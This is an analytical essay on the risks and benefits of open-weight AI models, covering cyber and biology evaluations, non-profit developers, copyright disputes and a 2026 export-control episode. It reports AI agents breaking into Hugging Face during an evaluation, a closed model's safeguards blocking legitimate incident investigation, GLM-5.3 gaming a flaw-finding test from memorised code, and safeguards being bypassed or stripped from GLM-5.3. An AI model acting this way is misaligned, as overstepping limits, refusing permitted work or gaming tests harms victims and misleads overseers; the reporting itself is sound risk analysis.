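Faster diffusion has benefits as well. Cottier (2022), in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, sets the risk of faster progress and more developers able to misuse powerful AI against closer scrutiny of leading developers, faster alignment research and better defences. He doesn't combine these into a single figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The risk is greater if safety research needs calendar time and smaller if it mainly needs access to good models.

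### What a few months are worth

A four-month lead is worth whatever customers will pay a closed company for the best model during that time. Lambert still pays for a closed model, and thinks closed models stay valuable because they keep making new tasks possible. But many customers don't need the best model. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

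Keeping methods secret may delay a wealthy government with skilled engineers by only weeks, and it can use that time to train its own model. A criminal without that much money has to wait for someone to publish the weights of a comparable model, which currently takes around four to six months for general ability. Anyone who can rent enough processors can then run it. Someone with only a home computer waits longer, though Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

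Defenders gain the most from a delay if they can finish their work before it ends. Four months is long enough to fix many software flaws but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, so a delay helps them little if the developer keeps the model's dangerous abilities secret from them too. Each new capability brings a new delay of a few months, but no company can extend it alone, because it ends as soon as any developer close behind publishes its weights.

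## How much harm does an open release add?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can use them as freely as anyone else. But some of those criminals could have done the same harm with older software, a search engine or a closed model. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. People often disagree about open weights because they compare the release with different alternatives.

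### Six steps to an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that computer security specialists use to assess threats. The paper's 25 authors include EleutherAI's Stella Biderman and people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, so supporters of open models had a large say in it. The method itself doesn't favour either side. It has six steps:

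1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government would use the same model differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model that provides facts about a virus already on Wikipedia adds nothing.
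5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including by using open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

An analyst can compare an open release with the world as it is, or with selling access to the same model through an interface. The second comparison also requires checking how well the interface's safeguards work, because a closed model with weak safeguards may be little safer than an open one.

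Kapoor and colleagues used the method to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One was the cybersecurity part of Seger and colleagues' case for withholding weights. They concluded that these studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. The same criticism applies to anyone who says the added risk is small without measuring it.

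Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of software flaws shows how much an estimate of marginal risk can depend on its assumptions. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. Attackers and defenders had both used automatic tools to find flaws for years, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. A company can monitor the users of a closed model, but it can't easily tell who is misusing it, because looking for flaws is often legitimate work. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

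They also acknowledge that the method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### One release and seven releases

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that unskilled criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into small firms' computers. Existing defences stop 9,000 immediately, and 10% of the other 1,000 succeed, so there are 100 break-ins a year. A developer then releases an open-weight model that raises that success rate to 11%, which adds 10 break-ins a year. If firms respond with a new defence that prevents 4 of those 10, the release adds 6. If the new success rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 10% to 13%, the release adds between 0 and 30 break-ins a year before firms respond.

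An open release also adds less harm if another developer would soon have published an equally good model. If that would have happened four months later, the release adds about 3 break-ins in total, because the other 7 in the first year would have happened anyway.

Now suppose that seven developers each release a model, one after another, and that each model raises the number of break-ins by 10% over the level just before. If $R_0$ is the original number and $m$ is the proportional increase from each release, the number after $n$ releases is

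$$R_n = R_0(1+m)^n$$

With $R_0 = 100$ and $m = 0.1$, this gives:

| Releases so far | Break-ins a year | Added by the latest release | Added by all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 121 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 133 | 12 | 33 |
| 4 | 146 | 13 | 46 |
| 5 | 161 | 15 | 61 |
| 6 | 177 | 16 | 77 |
| 7 | 195 | 18 | 95 |

Every developer can truthfully say that its model increased break-ins by only a tenth, yet the total has nearly doubled. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also points out that judging releases one at a time can miss their combined effect.

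Measuring every model against the original 100 break-ins would show the increase, but it would also attribute 95 break-ins to the seventh developer, when withholding its model would have prevented only 18. The figure of 18 is the right one for a single developer deciding whether to publish, while a government writing a rule for all seven needs the figure of 95.

Defenders can use the models too. If they used each new model to prevent a tenth of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed, each release would multiply the total by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after seven releases there would be about 93 break-ins a year. Whether a series of releases does harm therefore depends on small differences between what attackers and defenders gain, and these are very hard to measure.

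### Abusive images

The clearest harm so far comes from open image generators. People were making sexual images of others without their consent long before these models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. One Telegram bot used these older methods to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The existing risk was large, but Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable.

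Kapoor and colleagues reason that users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted copy, people with no expertise can use it. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get round its restrictions. By early 2024 people had used open models to make vast amounts of such images, and several incidents had clearly harmed real people. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

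Non-consensual intimate images made with open image models are difficult to defend against because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically remove the models from circulation. Websites can take down the images and the copies of models that users have adapted to make them, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms, but people can still share the material through anonymous or encrypted services.

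None of this harm required a frontier model, so EleutherAI's practice of staying well behind the strongest models would not have prevented it. Releasing another image generator of the same quality today might add very little harm, because the earlier ones are still available.

### Government tests of hacking ability

Government institutes have tested how well open models can attack computers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

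AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

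These results produced the estimated lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 much better than open models in general. On the simulated company network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how comparable they are.

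AISI treats the results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. It also thinks the tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The results don't show whether open models will match the much larger jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

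Price may matter as well as ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were worried about GLM-5.2 because of its price.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses Zhipu's name outside China, concludes that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI also compared it with newer closed models:

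| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack on a known browser flaw) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| FrontierScience (difficult science problems) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

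For these tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' filters and other outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, which ordinary customers can't do. Criminals might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger closed model that refuses them, so the marginal risk could be greater than one would estimate from the scores.

GLM-5.2 had some built-in safeguards. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw without any stated malicious purpose.

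In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no one defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

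On ExploitBench, K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models gained it in an average of 20 tasks.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two weeks later than planned because of extra safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws. By Zhipu's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

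On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April but offered only to trusted defenders. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but accepted that defenders can benefit too.

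*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance. On Anthropic's private test of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 can complete some tasks that earlier open models could not.

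Anthropic also measured how much human work an attack took. In one session, a researcher spent less than an hour over a day supervising GLM-5.3, which found unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack. In another, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Researchers ran both sessions, so a novice might not have got the same results.

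Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against the protected Claude models. Anthropic also tested a copy of GLM-5.3 altered to remove its safeguards. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the altered copy refused about 3% and 2%, compared with more than 90% before the change. Kumari adds that several outside developers published their own altered copies within days of the launch.

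Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic, which sells closed models, was considering a stock market listing. It found the result about altered copies unsurprising, because people often publish altered versions of open models. It also noted that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power, though attackers with enough money could rent it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, so independent results are useful. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index and put the lag at six to seven months. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually capable, but they place it behind the best closed models available at the time. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos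 Preview on one benchmark, which does not make it as capable overall.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap. It had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

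Irregular also found a reason to doubt scores for finding flaws. Its researchers put flaws into open source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model succeeded partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can notice what a tester has changed, but its memory would help much less with a flaw that has always been in the program, because it has no clean version to remember. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so their scores may be inflated as well.

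GLM-5.3 probably added more cybersecurity risk than any earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could not match its results, and the public could not use Mythos Preview. But these results measure ability and don't count attacks on real victims, so nobody can yet quantify the harm.

### What defenders gain

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with a closed model, the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. An investigator has to show a model the attackers' code and commands, and a safeguard may not be able to distinguish this from a request for help with an attack.

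The incident also gives some reason to doubt that closed models are the safe alternative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its strongest models closed, and investigators used a model that anyone could download.

The marginal benefit of an open release, like its marginal risk, depends on the alternatives. If the closed model's developer had already approved Hugging Face's security team for unrestricted use, the team might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a company under attack can't wait long for approval, and small organisations may never think to apply in advance. They may also prefer not to send records of a break-in to an outside company.

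Zhipu made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. The company said developers of open source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed developers should not control those tools.

Closed models have helped defenders too. Trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. Kumari reports that Anthropic also told the browser's maintainer about the flaws GLM-5.3 had found. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. This was still true in 2026 for organisations in Anthropic's programme, but much less true for other defenders.

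These examples show that open and closed models can both help defenders, but they don't show whether defenders gain more than attackers. A large software company can usually fix a flaw in the few months before open models catch up with closed ones, but a small hospital running old software may not be able to.

### Biology

The possible harm is far greater in biology, and the evidence is weaker. OpenAI ran the most useful developer tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web, and for cybersecurity they used hacking challenges. They wanted to know what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, which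 testing only the official version would not show.

The altered versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that even very thorough fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss up to "High".

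OpenAI then compared the model with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than most because it accounts for how people can modify a model after its release. It also compares the model with both a fixed limit and what is already public. But OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself, and people may later find better ways to improve the same weights. The tests also measured the model alone, though it matters more whether the model helps a person do something they otherwise couldn't.

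Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that tested people and found that language models did not significantly improve participants' access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 addressed that practical question more directly, testing whether models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with biology laboratory work. It found no significant difference on its main measure. This is some of the best evidence against claims that those models could greatly help novices.

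The trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Suppose it had two equal groups and a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%. With 153 participants, it would miss that difference more often than not. The result also applies only to novices. Someone with laboratory training might benefit more because they could recognise good advice and act on it. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

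A later CAISI assessment found that the open model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether its answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, but not that it could help someone make a weapon.

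The science scores in the same assessment are also worrying. GLM-5.2 scored only 1.5 percentage points below Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, though it was far behind at building attacks on software. Both science tests include biology alongside physics and chemistry, so open models may trail by less in scientific knowledge than in hacking. But answering exam questions is very different from growing a virus, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

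OpenAI's comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models available then. A developer that used the same comparison after GLM-5.2 was released could release a more capable model and still report that it added little. OpenAI's test against a fixed level avoids this problem, as long as the company doesn't change the level.

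## Can non-profits balance the large companies?

Some people accept that open models add risk but support them anyway, because they don't want a few companies to control AI. EleutherAI lists preventing such control as part of its mission. The companies have at least three kinds of power: to build frontier models, to know how models work, and to decide who may use them. Having one doesn't guarantee the others. A student with Olmo 3's data and checkpoints can learn more about it than about any model OpenAI sells, but could not afford to build either model. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 can use it without asking Moonshot each time, but can't find out what text Moonshot trained it on.

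### What the open groups can afford

EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Companies have supplied most of its computing. Google and CoreWeave provided processors for its early models, and Stability AI provided them for Pythia. When EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023, its backers also included Hugging Face, the cloud company Lambda and the design company Canva. It has had a lot of influence for its size. It has produced over 200 papers, and its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times.

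Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, is much bigger. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and it had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to the technology news site GeekWire. *OLMo* (2024) reports that Ai2 trained its first language model partly on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and partly on a company's processors. In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

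The $2.75 million that Ai2 quotes for Olmo 3 covers only running the finished method for the 32-billion-parameter model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) also counts experiments and failed runs, for both sizes of the model, and reports a total of 8.34 million processor-hours, 82% of them for development. At the same $2 an hour, this would cost nearly $17 million before salaries. Ai2 also used 4.9 million hours on less powerful chips at Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training text.

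Governments have also paid for open models. In 2022, BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using computing worth about €3 million provided by French research bodies. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters.

| Developer or model | Means | Who provided them |
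|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 15 staff, a dozen or so volunteers and collaborators | Donors, grants and companies lending processors |
| BLOOM (2022) | Over 1,000 volunteers, computing worth about €3 million | French public research bodies |
| Apertus (2025) | University researchers, a national supercomputer | The Swiss public |
| Ai2 | About 200 staff; nearly $17 million of computing for Olmo 3 | Allen's foundation, NSF, Nvidia |
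| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion of computing for research | Investors and customers |

The OpenAI figure, an estimate by Epoch AI, is about 300 times what Olmo 3's computing would have cost, and frontier companies have expanded since 2024. Most of this money doesn't go on final training runs, which account for only 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies, according to an estimate cited by Morrison and colleagues. Non-profits and companies both spend mainly on experiments, but a company can try far more ideas before it commits to a method.

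The gap looks much smaller when only the final training runs are compared. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million processor-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 1.4 million for Olmo 3.1, an updated version of Olmo 3. But OpenAI could draw on years of unpublished work on stronger models when it designed gpt-oss.

### How good the fully open models are

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 with other fully open models and with Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba:

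| Model | Training data public? | MATH | GPQA (science questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Yes | 96.2 | 57.5 | 83.3 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | Yes | 94.5 | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Yes | 36.2 | 27.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | No | 95.4 | 67.3 | 90.2 |

Olmo 3.1 does about as well as Qwen 3 in mathematics but worse in science and programming. This is impressive because Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as much text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, which doesn't reason at length before answering. But Apertus has more than twice as many weights as Olmo, and its developers trained it on more than twice as much text, so access to a national supercomputer does not guarantee a strong model.

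None of these models is close to the frontier. Qwen 3 came out in 2025, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as Olmo 3.1. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo and left Ai2 in 2026, wrote in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects that the models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even among models of similar size.

### Ai2's difficult year

In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down to work on AI at the largest scale. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that a non-profit struggles to do research on the largest models, and that Ai2 had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

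GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, had also stopped providing a general annual budget and begun asking for proposals. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the foundation prefers applied AI to costly frontier research. That choice is understandable, since OpenAI's research computing for 2024 alone would have used up the foundation's endowment.

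Ai2 is still working on open models. Hilf said it had full funding for everything planned for 2026, and its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said on Ai2's blog that open models "remain fundamental to what we do". A new computing cluster for the NSF project came online in May, and Ai2's latest training software, Olmo-core 3, can train large models that use only some of their weights for each token. But $152 million over five years is about $30 million a year, which will not pay for a frontier model. Hilf has said roughly the same, and non-profits cannot currently balance the companies' power to build one.

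### Knowing how models work

It is much more plausible that non-profits can balance the companies' knowledge. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that published experiments save other laboratories the expense of repeating them, so each hour of computing produces more knowledge for the field. This seems right, but it reduces the companies' advantage less than Ai2 suggests, because they can also read the published work and add it to what they already know.

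Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure. On a recent visit to a leading university, he heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. Outsiders have used Ai2's releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, among other things. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with checkpoints from throughout training. Olmicro is meant to update Pythia, because language models have changed a lot since 2023. A small group can produce something more useful for studying how training works than anything the companies offer.

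Non-profits can't balance the large companies on every subject. When NSF announced the Ai2 award, it said the cost of powerful models had outgrown the budgets of university laboratories and limited what academics could study. Lambert thinks fully open recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a reasoning model or an agent, are about as far behind as they have ever been. Much recent progress has come from that stage, so outsiders understand the basic process better than the methods used in the strongest products.

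Companies can also hire the people who understand those methods. Lambert worries that the public will have fewer independent scientists to explain AI and will have to rely on companies it distrusts. Ai2's papers and data are still public, but the researchers who produced them have moved to Microsoft, one of the companies that Ai2 was supposed to counterbalance.

### The Pile and the cost of disclosure

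EleutherAI's Pile led to the kind of copyright dispute that companies avoid by keeping their data secret. About 12% of the Pile was Books3, a collection of books copied from the pirate website Bibliotik. Authors could check whether their books were in Books3, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had used them for GPT-3.

In July 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had Books3 taken offline. That October authors sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but they later dropped their claims against EleutherAI. By 2024 the whole Pile had disappeared from its original site, though copies were still available elsewhere. Anyone who wants to retrace Pythia's training may therefore need an unofficial copy of the data.

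Companies had also used the Pile. In 2024 journalists reported that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had trained models on its subtitles, which EleutherAI had collected from tens of thousands of YouTube videos. YouTube said such collection broke its terms. Three authors sued Anthropic that August over pirated books, including those in Books3. The case ended in the $1.5 billion settlement, which covered copies from other pirate libraries, not Books3. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful.

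Authors also sued OpenAI in 2023, so secrecy did not keep companies out of court. But a company can pay lawyers and settle, while a lawsuit could ruin a group with 15 staff. Copyright disputes therefore cost non-profits more relative to their means, even though these groups gave their datasets away for free.

EleutherAI's answer was the Common Pile, which it released in June 2025 with Hugging Face, the US Library of Congress and researchers from more than a dozen institutions. It contains 8 terabytes of text, about nine times as much as the Pile. All of it is in the public domain or has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, so the team left out works whose licences forbid commercial use. The team had to do much of the licence checking by hand. Some errors may remain, because people sometimes post a work online under a licence they had no right to grant.

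The team then trained two models with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing. This suggests that openly licensed text is not much worse for training than ordinary web text. But Llama 2 was already two years old, and there is far less openly licensed text than ordinary text. Ai2's pretraining pool for Olmo 3 has 9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages that their owners never openly licensed. At present, a non-profit therefore can't easily train on as much text as a company does and still publish its data with little legal risk.

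### Who releases the strongest open-weight models

Non-profits do not release the strongest downloadable models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from China, and names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American companies also publish the weights of some models.

| Developer | Open-weight models | What it usually withholds |
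|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Training data and some training code |
| Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba | GLM-5.3, V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8 | Training data |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Some of its training data |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Training data and its strongest models |
| OpenAI, Google | gpt-oss, Gemma | Training data, training code and their strongest models |

Nvidia discloses more than the others and has published large parts of the Nemotron training data. It can do this because it earns its money from chips and benefits whenever more people train or run models.

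Moonshot had a different reason for publishing its weights. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets Moonshot benefit from computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. American restrictions on chip exports make this more attractive to Chinese developers. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 while other companies host it.

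The main competition for closed American models comes from companies that publish weights because it suits their business, and they could stop. Meta has already become more cautious, and Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases. A non-profit such as Ai2 is less likely to restrict its releases for commercial reasons, but its funders can change their priorities.

Hedlin wants the US government to promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Some of these developers struggle to attract investors, who see less profit in a model that anyone can have for free. He thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars, at least 60 times the NSF and Nvidia award to Ai2.

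### Whether openness strengthens large firms

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024) that openness alone will not spread power more widely and may even concentrate it. They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But a developer also needs computing power, data, skilled workers, software and a way to reach customers. A few large firms control most of these resources, and a free model increases demand for them.

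They add that outsiders who build on a company's open software improve it for free and learn to work the way the company prefers. The company can then hire them or copy their best ideas. It can also appeal to openness when it lobbies against regulation.

The non-profits' history supports much of this. EleutherAI built its training software, GPT-NeoX, on code from Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia paid for half of Ai2's largest project and supplies its chips. Microsoft hired the core of the team that had shown how to train a good model cheaply. Nvidia and Microsoft also led the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open weights, which AI Central links to the signatories' commercial interests.

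One reply is that large companies don't all gain from the same things. Kimi K3 brings business to the cloud companies that host it and takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers gain too, because although they still have to rent processors, they can change suppliers without changing models. Two days before the July letter, 179 start-ups told the White House that access to foreign open-weight models was a matter of commercial survival.

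It is also unclear what non-profits should do differently. Keeping the Pile and Pythia secret would not have weakened Nvidia, but it would have left students knowing less. Widder, Whittaker and West are right that openness cannot replace competition law or public investment in computing. But their argument is stronger on the power to build models than on the knowledge that fully open models provide, because a student learns just as much from Pythia whether or not Nvidia profits from it.

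### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, a US government export control order required Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. Its other models were not affected.

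The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's objection that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. These are the company's own claims about its product. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* still could not say how serious the weakness was, or whether the government had acted out of security concerns, dislike of Anthropic, or both.

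The Commerce Department eased the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). A letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic now sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Free Press Journal.

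*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode shows how much customers of a closed model depend on decisions they have no part in. A European hospital or an American start-up could lose Fable 5 in an evening because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that open models can help prevent governments from interfering with access to information and services.

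Supporters of withholding would point out that this ability to withdraw a model is one of their main reasons for keeping weights closed. If the weakness in Fable 5 had been serious, the order might have prevented harm. Open weights also protect users only in part, because most organisations would have to rent the hardware to run Kimi K3, and a government could order the hosting company to stop running it.

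Non-profits did little to reduce this dependence, because nobody who needed Fable 5 could have replaced it with Olmo 3. The nearest substitutes were Anthropic's older models, rival closed models and the best Chinese open-weight ones.

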